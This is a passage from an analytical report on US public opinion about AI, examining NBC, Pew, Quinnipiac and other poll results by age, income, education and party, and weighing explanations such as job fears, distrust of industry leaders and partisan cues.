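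He told NBC that economic circumstances and education were "strongly dividing attitudes" and that people with more education were less negative, according to RankedBrief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*. He thought the concerns mattered most to younger voters and women under 50. AI's net rating was -44 among voters aged 18 to 34 and -41 among women aged 18 to 49, while men over 50 and upper-class voters each gave it +2. Smith also reported that about three quarters of office workers had used AI recently (77% of those in professional or managerial jobs and 74% of other white-collar staff), compared with half of blue-collar workers and 30% of retired people.

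The Washington Times mislabeled two of these groups, giving -44 as the rating among men aged 18 to 34 and -41 among women of the same age. Its readers would conclude that young men dislike AI a little more than young women do, which the figures don't show.

President Trump responded to the fear about work by saying that people had also predicted earlier technologies would kill jobs. They had, and the total number of jobs kept growing over the long run. Some voters make the same comparison. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* quotes a Democrat who likened AI to the Industrial Revolution and recommended learning new skills, but who also conceded that "people lost jobs then too". Trump's answer doesn't address most of the fear, because job growth over several decades does little for someone who can't find a first job this year.

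### How far to trust the group ratings

All of Roberts's evidence comes from parts of the sample, which have larger margins of error than the whole. If 72% of the 250 or so voters under 35 took a side on AI, as in the whole sample, the margin on their net rating is

1.96 × √((0.72 − 0.44²) / 250) ≈ 0.09

so the true figure could be anywhere from -53 to -35. "Upper-class" presumably means the 19% who called themselves upper middle class or well-to-do. For about 190 people, the margin is 12 points, and their +2 could really be -10. It would be rash to say that well-off voters like AI.

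The highest and lowest ratings also tend to be exaggerated. Pollsters usually break results down for dozens of groups, and reporters naturally pick out the most striking. A group can end up at the bottom of the list partly because it dislikes AI and partly because its rating came out low by chance. The -44 and the -41 aren't separate pieces of evidence either, since women aged 18 to 34 belong to both groups.

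The main contrast still holds, because the 46-point gap between voters under 35 and men over 50 is much larger than its margin of error of about 14 points. But the two groups differ in sex as well as age, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of age alone.

### Using AI at work and fearing it

Exposure to AI at work looks like a poor explanation by itself for why people dislike it. About three quarters of managers and office workers use AI, so if exposure caused dislike, they should dislike it most. But many of them have degrees, and Roberts found that negativity toward AI falls with education.

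Fear of losing out to AI explains the dislike better than exposure to AI does, because exposed workers don't always feel threatened. A senior lawyer may use AI every day and expect to earn more from it, while the assistant who used to draft the contracts expects to be replaced. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reported on a survey of workers by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, in which 40% of those earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. About half of the higher earners used AI at work at least a few times a month, compared with a quarter or fewer of the lower earners, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026).

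The same pattern shows up by industry. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 26% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services thought AI would help them more than hurt them. In hospitality, services and the arts, where AI can do less of the work, only 14% thought so.

Voters with less education also worry more about being replaced. In June 2026, roughly 40% of those with a high school degree or less were very concerned about AI taking their jobs, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll*. This fits Roberts's account but is a little surprising, because the most prominent warnings were about office work. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Perhaps people without college degrees expect more trouble finding another job if they lose theirs.

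The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Patterns in the poll data* reports that, in an Elon University survey about AI's effects by 2040, graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to expect harm to privacy, elections, equality of wealth and civility. An overall rating of AI combines these worries with worries about work. Roberts still found that graduates are less negative overall, which suggests that something outweighs their other concerns. One possibility is that their jobs are more secure.

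### Age, money or familiarity

Three other explanations could produce similar results to fear for jobs. People who are short of money may dislike AI along with everything else about the economy. Younger people may object to it for reasons that have little to do with pay, such as its effect on art or friendship. And people who use AI may get used to it. Well-off people use it more, so this would make it more popular among them.

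Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in the week before the NBC poll began, enough to give steadier estimates for each group. Pew asked people about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, not how they feel about it now. The figures are percentages of each group.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect positive impact | Expect negative impact | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 22 | 36 | -14 |
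| Women | 47 | 11 | 43 | -32 |
| Ages 18–29 | 66 | 14 | 48 | -34 |
| Ages 30–49 | 61 | 17 | 39 | -22 |
| Ages 50–64 | 42 | 18 | 38 | -20 |
| Ages 65 and over | 23 | 15 | 35 | -20 |
| Lower income | 41 | 14 | 40 | -26 |
| Middle income | 49 | 16 | 42 | -26 |
| Upper income | 66 | 23 | 33 | -10 |

Familiarity with chatbots can't explain all the differences in the table. Adults under 30 and adults with upper incomes use chatbots at the same rate, 66%, but the young are the most pessimistic group and the well-off are the least. Men and women use chatbots at almost the same rate, but their views differ by 18 points. People don't seem to have become calmer over time either. *Why are workers resisting AI* (Sanders, 2026) reported Gallup's February finding that frequent use of AI at work and alarm about being replaced had both increased. Many workers who avoided AI gave other reasons, including ethical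 objections and data privacy.

The gap between women and men in Pew's results is larger than the 14-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults. So sex, not just age, probably explains some of the difference between young voters and men over 50 in the NBC poll.

The jobs explanation does not fit well with the views of people past working age. In Pew's survey, 28% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to affect them personally in a negative way, the same share as among people aged 50 to 64. If dislike of AI came mainly from fear for one's own job, it should drop sharply around retirement. Retired people can worry about their grandchildren's jobs, but that would hardly count as an effect on themselves.

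Income is a better predictor, and other pollsters have found the same. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist commenting on an April 2025 poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), said lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. A year later, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more told Fox News they had a favorable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

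The best support for the jobs explanation comes from changes over time. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew results by age from 2024 and June 2026 on whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US and whether its growing use in daily life made people more concerned than excited.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 | Change | More concerned, 2024 | 2026 | Change |
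|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 | 39 | 55 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 | 47 | 51 | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 | +5 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 | 56 | 47 | -9 |

The more an age group's pessimism about jobs grew, the more its general concern grew. With four groups, the two sets of changes would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, so this is only weak evidence. The levels of pessimism and concern show the opposite pattern, since people aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect fewer jobs and the most likely to be concerned. Something else must worry them.

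The age pattern is less settled than the NBC result suggests. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels that March and found 18- to 34-year-olds the most optimistic age group, with 47% optimistic and 36% pessimistic. Among the lower-wage workers surveyed for Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), those under 45 were more likely to view AI positively, although 49% of the whole sample thought they could lose their jobs to it. Young people who sign up to take surveys online may be unusually comfortable with technology. Pew avoids some of that problem by recruiting its panel by mail from a list of home addresses, and its results for young people agree with NBC's. Bentley University and Gallup's results do too, with nearly half of adults under 30 saying AI did more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively,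 poll finds*. Young adults are probably more negative than older adults, but by less than -44 implies.

Young adults' dislike of AI may be part of a wider pessimism. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reported on a survey of 18- to 34-year-olds by the firm Generation Lab, in which 48% called the national economy poor and 78% thought finding a job would be at least somewhat difficult. The firm's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, described them as "thumbs-down on everything" and said AI was an easy thing to blame. Yet 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, which is easier to explain by a bad job market than by a fear of AI in particular.

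### Comparisons that would settle it

Hart Research and Public Opinion Strategies already have most of the data needed to separate these explanations. They recorded each voter's age, schooling, occupation and class, and they asked half the sample whether their finances were getting better (27%), staying about the same (35%) or getting worse (38%). The most useful comparisons would hold all but one of these constant:

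- Young and old voters whose finances are improving. If the young are still far more negative, money isn't the main reason.
- Users and non-users of the same age and education, which would show whether familiarity goes with approval once class is out of the way.
- Employed and retired voters in their early sixties. They belong to the same generation, but only the employed can lose a job to AI.
- Young office workers and young electricians or nurses. Fear for jobs predicts that the office workers should be more negative, because AI can do more of their work.

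The NBC sample is too small for this comparison. About 40% of its voters were professionals, managers or white-collar workers. If that share held among those under 35, the sample would include only about 100 young office workers, and the margin of error on their net rating would be about 14 points. NBC's September survey of more than 7,000 adults would be a much better size, or the pollsters could repeat the question and combine several polls. Even then, the comparison couldn't prove what caused the dislike, because people who take up office work differ from electricians in other ways.

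### What had happened to young workers

Voters can fear for their jobs whether or not the fear is justified. But if AI had cut hiring, they would have more evidence for that fear than headlines.

Smith's report cited *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers, and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After generative AI spread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The economists suggested that AI can replace a new graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than experience gained over years on the job.

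The 16% fall is relative to the change in the least exposed jobs. If a firm's young staff in those jobs grew from 100 to 110, a 16% relative fall would mean that its young staff in the most exposed jobs went from 100 to about 92.

The economists compared workers within the same firm and month, so a bad year for the whole firm can't explain the result, but a shock that hit some occupations harder than others could. Critics pointed out that interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and that technology companies had hired too many programmers during the pandemic and were correcting the mistake. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the decline remained when they left out technology jobs, which answers part of the objection. But a manager short of money might still cut junior marketing jobs before warehouse jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

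In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab used a government survey of households to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole economy. The mix had changed only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology, such as the arrival of the internet, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is compatible with the finding about young workers in exposed jobs, because they are a small part of the workforce.

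Only about one voter in twenty in the NBC poll was aged 22 to 25, and only some of those would have worked in occupations exposed to AI. Job losses among these young workers can't have produced a national rating of -20, or even the -44 among everyone under 35. If fear for jobs explains those ratings, either the workers' friends and parents disliked AI on their behalf, or people were reacting to predictions of job losses.

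News of a lost job does travel. In the Generation Lab survey, 3% of young adults believed they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, and another 24% knew someone who had. If 3% of people have a story like that, and each person knows nine others well enough to hear it, the share who know at least one is

1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24%

In reality, job losses cluster in some circles of friends, but a quarter of a generation can still know someone affected by a rare event.

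### Layoffs and jobs that never appeared

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month. The total is about a tenth of what the Generation Lab answers imply, since 3% of Americans aged 18 to 34 is more than 2 million people. Either companies rarely admit to replacing people with AI, or many young adults blame AI for jobs they lost for other reasons. Goldman did see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

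A count of layoffs misses people whom companies never hired. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and high interest rates or work sent abroad could account for some of it. But a hiring freeze hurts people looking for their first office job more than those who already have one, so it fits young people's hostility better than layoffs do. It fits Roberts's education finding less well, because graduates apply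 for most of those jobs.

Data centers have also created jobs. The Washington Times took its data center figures from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and Goldman estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above trend. But a laid-off copywriter is unlikely to move into construction, and many of these jobs end when the building is finished.

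Goldman's count supports Futurism's claim that employers had used AI to justify mass layoffs. Employers have some motive to do this, since investors may prefer a company that is automating to one that is short of customers. The Washington Times also reported a survey by Careerminds, a workforce development firm, in which roughly a third of companies that had made AI-focused layoffs had since rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut. In those cases, AI evidently couldn't do all the work, or customers didn't like the results. Laid-off workers had still heard that AI was the reason, and they could dislike AI for that even if their employer was wrong.

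## The Blaze: an industry that earned its distrust

In a column for The Blaze, Donald Kendal blamed AI companies as much as the technology. According to the summary under the headline, the industry "earned the people's distrust" and is running out of time to fix it. An editor may have written that summary, but Kendal makes much the same case in the column.

Kendal directs the Emerging Issues Center at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, according to the author's note on an earlier Kendal column. The institute also does its own polling on AI, and its *Heartland Daily Podcast* describes a survey with the pollster Rasmussen that found people were worried about AI and favored government action.

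### Kendal's "perfect storm"

Kendal first blamed science fiction, arguing that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had primed people to expect the worst. But men over 50, many of whom were young when *The Terminator* came out in 1984, gave AI a net rating of +2 in the NBC poll, while voters under 35 gave it -44. Films may even make the danger harder to take seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that Hollywood's versions lead audiences to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains.

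After the threat to white-collar jobs, Kendal turned to "AI slop", the low-effort articles, images and videos that people generate to attract clicks. This plausibly irritates people, since 28% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that they had shared a video and later learned it was AI-generated. Some of them may blame whoever posted the video, though, or the site that showed it to them.

He then argued that both left and right distrust the companies building AI, the left because it has long objected to corporate power and the right because it is angry about censorship on social media and about ESG, the use of environmental, social and governance standards to steer investment. Most of these grievances are older than ChatGPT and concern social media and finance. Google and Meta, which also build AI, have been part of the fights over social media, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly inherited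 this distrust from other companies.

The last two causes of distrust Kendal gave were AI leaders' own warnings of catastrophe and the concentration of power. He wrote that algorithms already influence what people read and buy, and that better AI will give a handful of corporations, or the government, more influence over opinion and culture. He asked who designs these systems, whose values they embed and who answers for their failures.

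As a first step, Kendal wanted the industry to commit publicly to free speech, individual liberty and personal autonomy. This could reassure people who fear censorship or control, but it would not reassure those who fear losing their jobs, and a strong commitment to free speech might leave more slop online. Kendal had also favored this remedy before the NBC poll, writing in another column that voters in both parties wanted AI systems to protect speech and respect human conscience.

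### What he took from the poll

The summary under the headline calls AI "only slightly more popular than the ayatollahs in Iran". AI's net rating was -20, which is closer to Stephen Colbert's +10 than to Iran's -53. The pollsters asked about Iran rather than its rulers, and some people may feel differently about the two.

Kendal wrote that voters viewed AI "more negatively than every U.S. politician and institution," though he had correctly reported a paragraph earlier that AI ranked ahead of the Democratic Party. Several other subjects in the poll, such as ICE, also drew more negative answers than AI.

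Kendal also concluded that much of the public does not trust AI, but the pollsters had asked about feelings. Drivers can dislike speed cameras and still trust their readings. When Quinnipiac asked about trust in March 2026, 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, compared with 75% in April 2025. The share expecting AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points over the same period, so a loss of trust in AI's answers probably doesn't explain that rise. But people can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that runs it, and Kendal was writing mainly about the companies.

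### The warnings from Musk, Amodei and Hinton

Kendal reported three warnings from prominent figures in AI, and all three are genuine. Elon Musk made his remark about "only a 20% chance of annihilation" on Joe Rogan's podcast, in an episode that Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281* dates to February 28, 2025. The word "only" suggests he meant it partly as reassurance.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave his 25% figure at a conference in Washington that September, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. Kendal left out the 75% figure. In 2023, Amodei had put the risk that things would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023).

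According to NDTV, Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years, up from his earlier estimate of 10%. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

Kendal compared the situation to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted". One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, which is in the same range as the three estimates. But Hinton left Google in 2023, so the comparison doesn't fit him. The estimates also measure different things, since AI could go very badly without killing everyone, and only Hinton gave a deadline. AI researchers as a group were less alarmed. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, although the mean was 16%.

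In late January, about a month before the poll's interviews, Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

### Whether warnings change opinions

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect of such warnings in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about present harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

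The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four raising their rating by a point. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Whether or not they read the headlines, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, than a catastrophe.

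The experiment shows that warnings can change opinions slightly, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or what happens when people hear the same warning for three years. People who come to see AI as more powerful also may not like it any less.

A longer and more personal warning had a larger effect on some people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience before and after an hour of talk, discussion and questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Soares, who co-wrote the book. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of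 the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

These results are weak evidence about the voters in the NBC poll. People who spend an evening at a lecture on extinction aren't typical, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Even so, 61% of the audience gave the same answer before and after. Most voters have heard far less of the argument than that audience, perhaps only a headline or two.

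Trippenbach and his colleagues are more doubtful about such warnings. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They also report that public concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% across polls. If so, warnings of catastrophe don't explain growing hostility well, though they could have contributed to the dislike that already existed. However, the test measured which messages would move people to act, and a warning can make someone dislike AI without moving them to act.

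Amodei's warnings about job losses may have done more to make AI unpopular than his 25% estimate. Unlike extinction, unemployment is something most people have seen happen to someone they know. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that in May 2025 he told companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the coming job losses, which he thought could push unemployment to 10% to 20%.

### Whose interests AI serves

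Quinnipiac University asked poll respondents a question close to Kendal's claim about distrust of the industry, which was whether "AI development is being led by people or organizations that represent your interests". In April 2025, 5% said it was, 37% said it wasn't and 54% chose "don't know enough", which was one of the answers offered. In March 2026, 5% said it was, 47% said it wasn't and 46% didn't know enough.

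The ten-point rise in distrust is about twice the margin of error for a comparison of the two polls. It came almost entirely from a fall in the number of people who felt they didn't know enough. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who felt represented was

April 2025: 5 / (5 + 37) ≈ 12%

March 2026: 5 / (5 + 47) ≈ 10%

which is hardly a change. So the industry had few believers to lose. More people had formed an opinion of it, and nearly all of those opinions were unfavorable.

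The 5% is harder to interpret. Few people would say an oil company or a bank represents their interests, even if they are content with its fuel or loans. Quinnipiac didn't ask about other industries, so AI's figure could be unusually low or ordinary. Quinnipiac also left respondents to decide who leads AI development, and some may have been thinking of the government.

If distrust of the industry were the main reason people dislike AI, the groups that distrust it most should also be the most negative about AI itself. The March poll reports both as percentages of each group.

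| Group | AI's leaders don't represent them | Expect more harm than good in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 49 | 49 |
| Women | 45 | 61 |
| College degree | 54 | 51 |
| No college degree | 43 | 58 |
| Know a great deal about AI | 64 | 54 |
| Know hardly anything about AI | 29 | 61 |
| Republicans | 35 | 52 |
| Democrats | 54 | 59 |

Only the two parties fit the prediction. Women, people without degrees and people who know little about AI are less likely to distrust its leaders but more likely to expect harm from it. Their distrust is lower partly because they more often answered that they didn't know enough, so it may be understated. Distrust and dislike may also go together among individuals within each group, which Quinnipiac could check from its own data. But the table gives Kendal's explanation little support, and people can fear AI without having any opinion of those who run AI companies.

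### Distrust of elites in general

Americans may distrust AI's leaders simply because they distrust anyone with that much money and power. In the NBC poll, Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies asked 625 voters whether the "very rich and powerful are above the law" and protect each other when they do wrong, and 84% agreed while 14% disagreed. In the full sample, 59% agreed that the country's economic and political systems are "stacked against people like me". That matches the highest figure in the pollsters' series, which was recorded in April 1992, long before AI companies drew much public attention.

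Trippenbach and his colleagues suggest that many people see AI as one part of a "grievance complex", a set of social, technological and economic changes that make life more pressured and less stable. Wealthier people trust institutions more and are more optimistic about AI, perhaps because the system seems to be working for them.

The income figures in the March Quinnipiac poll are mixed. In households earning under $50,000, 60% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households earning over $200,000. But distrust of AI's leaders hardly varied with income, at 45% in the poorest group and 48% in the richest.

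The 84% is also too large to explain why some voters dislike AI and others don't. If the 625 voters were typical of the whole sample, then at least

84 + 26 − 100 = 10%

of voters both liked AI and believed the rich and powerful were above the law. That is well over a third of everyone who liked AI. Distrust of elites doesn't always extend to a particular rich and powerful person either, since 41% of voters felt positively about Trump.

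General distrust has not grown fast enough to explain the recent change. Agreement that the system is stacked against people rose by only two points between September 2022 and March 2026, while distrust of AI's leaders rose by ten points in eleven months. General distrust could still explain why the industry started with so little goodwill. People would probably have been suspicious of new companies run by billionaires even if those companies had behaved very well.

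### "Bad PR" or bad conduct

Angelo's Fortune article used the subheading "A powerful technology with bad PR", which implies that AI is better than its reputation and that the industry has explained it badly. The text under it doesn't support that. It mentions the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, a protest by California nurses over "untested" AI and predictions of job losses. It ends with a comment from Verasight that companies must address concerns about "trustworthiness, privacy, and social responsibility". Advertising won't satisfy a nurse who thinks a hospital is using an untested system and wants the hospital to test it.

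The headline on Kendal's column also refers to AI's PR, but adds that it is bad "for good reason". This difference affects what the industry should do. Learning more about AI and its makers should make people like them better if the industry has failed to communicate, but it won't help and may make things worse if the trouble is how companies behave.

Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll fit the first account fairly well. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 58% expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 31% expected more harm. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, 20% expected more good and 51% more harm. By March 2026, the best-informed group had turned negative too, with 40% expecting more good and 54% more harm. Each poll had fewer than 200 people in that group, but the 23-point rise in pessimism is about twice the margin of error. Their distrust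 of AI's leaders also rose, from 50% to 64%.

That counts against the idea that the industry only needs to explain itself better. But it doesn't prove misconduct, because people rated their own knowledge, different people answered each time, and those who follow AI closely also read the most bad news about it. The rise in pessimism could also reflect fear for jobs, which a company can cause without being dishonest.

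Kendal's column also offers little evidence of misconduct by AI companies. He mentions energy use, heavy spending and executives who gamble with civilization, but he names no broken promise or concealed danger. He could have used stronger examples, such as the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his death. Trippenbach and his colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025 with news about chatbots and suicide, including Raine's case. Releasing a product without adequate protection for children is wrong, and people can reasonably distrust a company that does it.

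The executives' warnings are harder to classify. A publicist would presumably advise Amodei to stop mentioning his 25% estimate. But if he believes it, keeping quiet would hide a serious danger from the public and give people better grounds for distrusting him. Kendal objects that companies keep building something they consider so dangerous, and neither a promise to respect free speech nor better PR would answer that objection.

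## The claim that both parties share the unease

Some outlets said that Democrats and Republicans share a dislike of AI. Laura Lomas wrote in YourTango that Americans agree about AI "no matter which side of the aisle they find themselves on".

Agreement between the parties would be a useful clue to why people dislike AI, though unlike layoffs or electricity bills, it isn't a reason in itself. If Democrats and Republicans felt the same way, people probably wouldn't be taking their opinion of AI from their party, and the causes would have to be things that bother both sides.

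But the NBC poll found a wide gap between the parties. Republicans were evenly split on AI, while Democrats who felt negatively about it outnumbered those who felt positively by almost three to one. Smith reported these results for NBC on March 10, three weeks before Lomas's article.

### What the outlets based it on

Lomas wrote that Americans dislike AI "across the board" and supported this with the national result, in which 26% of voters felt positively about it. A national figure can't show whether the parties agree. Republicans, including leaners, made up 42% of the sample, so in principle every voter who felt positively could have been a Republican.

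The two writers she quoted don't support her claim. Macy Meyer of CNET, a technology news site, described a "striking disconnect" between how widely AI has spread and what Americans think of it. That contrast between use and opinion would exist even if one party loved AI and the other hated it.

Lomas's other source was Rex Woodbury, a start-up investor who describes himself as a champion of AI. In Digital Native's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, he judged the public mood largely from TikTok comments and gave five reasons for the hostility, without mentioning political parties or the NBC poll. Lomas combined two of those reasons when she wrote that he blamed economic woes, then quoted him on the poor economy of late 2022 and on AI making people feel inferior at the things they take most pride in. Woodbury made the second point separately, about identity. He was thinking of people such as a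 graphic designer who sees software produce a "better" image in seconds, and that would hurt even in a good economy.

The Washington Times stressed a different kind of agreement, opening its news report with the finding that voters don't trust either party to handle AI. The report left out how each party's voters felt about AI itself. On March 16, the paper's commentary editor, Kelly Sadler, similarly complained that neither Democratic nor Republican politicians were debating AI's harms with any urgency. She listed lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, lost jobs, and the decline of reading and writing.

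Sadler thought voters were skeptical of AI because they had lived through the rise of the internet, which brought growth and convenience but also, in her account, depression and anxiety among the young. This is a reasonable explanation for unease that both parties share, since voters in both had that experience, but it doesn't explain why Democrats are so much more negative than Republicans.

### The results by party

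A party's effect on AI's national rating depends on how its voters feel and on how many of them there are. The net rating for the whole sample is roughly the sum of each group's net rating multiplied by its share of voters. For Democrats, including leaners, that is

0.42 × (−36) ≈ −15

so they account for about 15 of the 20 points by which AI's critics outnumber its fans. Republicans account for none, because their net rating is zero and any share of zero is zero.

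Smith doesn't say in the report whether NBC counted respondents who lean toward a party with that party or as independents, so the table shows both versions, using the party shares from Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies. Contributions are in points of the national net rating.

| Group | Positive | Negative | Net | Share, leaners in parties | Contribution | Share, leaners as independents | Contribution |
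|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 33 | 33 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Independents | 26 | 48 | -22 | 12 | -2.6 | 35 | -7.7 |
| Democrats | 20 | 56 | -36 | 42 | -15.1 | 30 | -10.8 |
| Total | | | | 96 | -17.8 | 96 | -18.5 |

Neither total reaches -20, because the table omits the 4% of voters who named another party or weren't sure, and because NBC rounded its percentages. Counting leaners as independents gives a slightly closer total, but rounding alone could produce a difference that small, so readers can't tell from the totals which method NBC used.

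The choice of how to count leaners matters for Democrats and independents. If Democrats had been as evenly split as Republicans, AI's national rating would have been about -5 with leaners counted in the parties, or about -9 with leaners counted as independents. Either way, Democrats' dislike accounts for more than half of AI's negative national rating.

A contribution of zero doesn't mean that Republicans are content with AI. A third of them view it negatively, and with leaners included they make up

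(0.42 × 33) / 46 ≈ 30%

of all AI's critics. By the same calculation, they make up a little over half of its fans. A reporter looking for Republicans who dislike AI would have no trouble finding them, and would find just as many who like it.

### Dislike and unease

People who call the dislike of AI bipartisan could mean that each party is negative on balance, that the two are equally negative, or that their voters want the same policies.

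The parties clearly differed in how negative they were about AI in the NBC poll. Their net ratings were 36 points apart, and the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, given about 420 voters in each party. If leaners are counted as independents, the margin rises to about 13 points, which is still much smaller than the gap.

Whether each party is negative on balance is harder to settle. The margin on the Republicans' net rating is

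1.96 × √(0.66 / 420) ≈ 0.08

or 8 points, so Republican voters could really have been mildly negative or mildly positive. Other polls suggest that they are split or positive. A slight majority of Republicans were favorable in the April Fox News poll. An undated survey by Navigator Research put AI's net favorability at +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and -8 among independents. That survey found a much friendlier public overall, but Republicans were again the most positive.

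Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported a May poll that asked people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Among Trump's 2024 voters, 42% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 42% thought the opposite. NBC's poll, which used a different pollster and a different question, found the same even split.

The claim is better supported if it is about worry rather than dislike. In the March Quinnipiac poll, a majority of each party expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the gap between the parties was only seven points.

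Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found even closer agreement. They surveyed 2,519 adults online for the University of Wisconsin-Madison in October 2025. Asked how risky AI would be for society, between 47% and 50% in each group of Republicans, Democrats and independents chose one of the two highest ratings. Similarly, 29% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats chose one of the top two ratings for AI's benefits. The summary misprints the share of Republicans who saw AI as at least somewhat beneficial as 84.2%. The detailed table gives 75.6%, almost exactly the same as for Democrats.

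So Republicans and Democrats may see similar dangers in AI and still feel differently about it. But the surveys were five months apart, and feelings could have become more partisan in that time. The NBC pollsters could check this with data they already have by comparing the party gap in feelings about AI with the party gap on whether its risks outweigh its benefits.

### Why Democrats are more negative

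Experience with AI doesn't explain the gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adult citizens that ran from February 17 to March 20, overlapping with the NBC poll. In the detailed results, 66% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Only 15% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans had never used it.

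The makeup of the parties explains a little. Women are more negative about AI than men, and more of them are Democrats. But suppose women's share of Democrats is 10 points higher than their share of Republicans. The 18-point difference that Pew found between men and women would then produce a party gap of

0.10 × 18 ≈ 2 points

out of 36. Democrats also tend to be younger, which would add a few more points at most.

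Fear for jobs may explain some of the rest. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. It isn't obvious why Democrats would be in that much more danger, since many people in both parties work in offices. Perhaps people who already distrust AI find it easier to imagine losing a job to it, in which case the worry is partly a result of the dislike.

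Donald Trump's support for AI may be another cause. His administration has made rapid AI development a priority, and some Democrats may dislike AI partly because he promotes it. His own voters may like it a bit more for the same reason. This is my best guess at the largest cause, but none of these polls tested it. An experiment could test it by telling half of the respondents about Trump's support for AI before asking all of them how they feel about AI.

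### Whether they want the same rules

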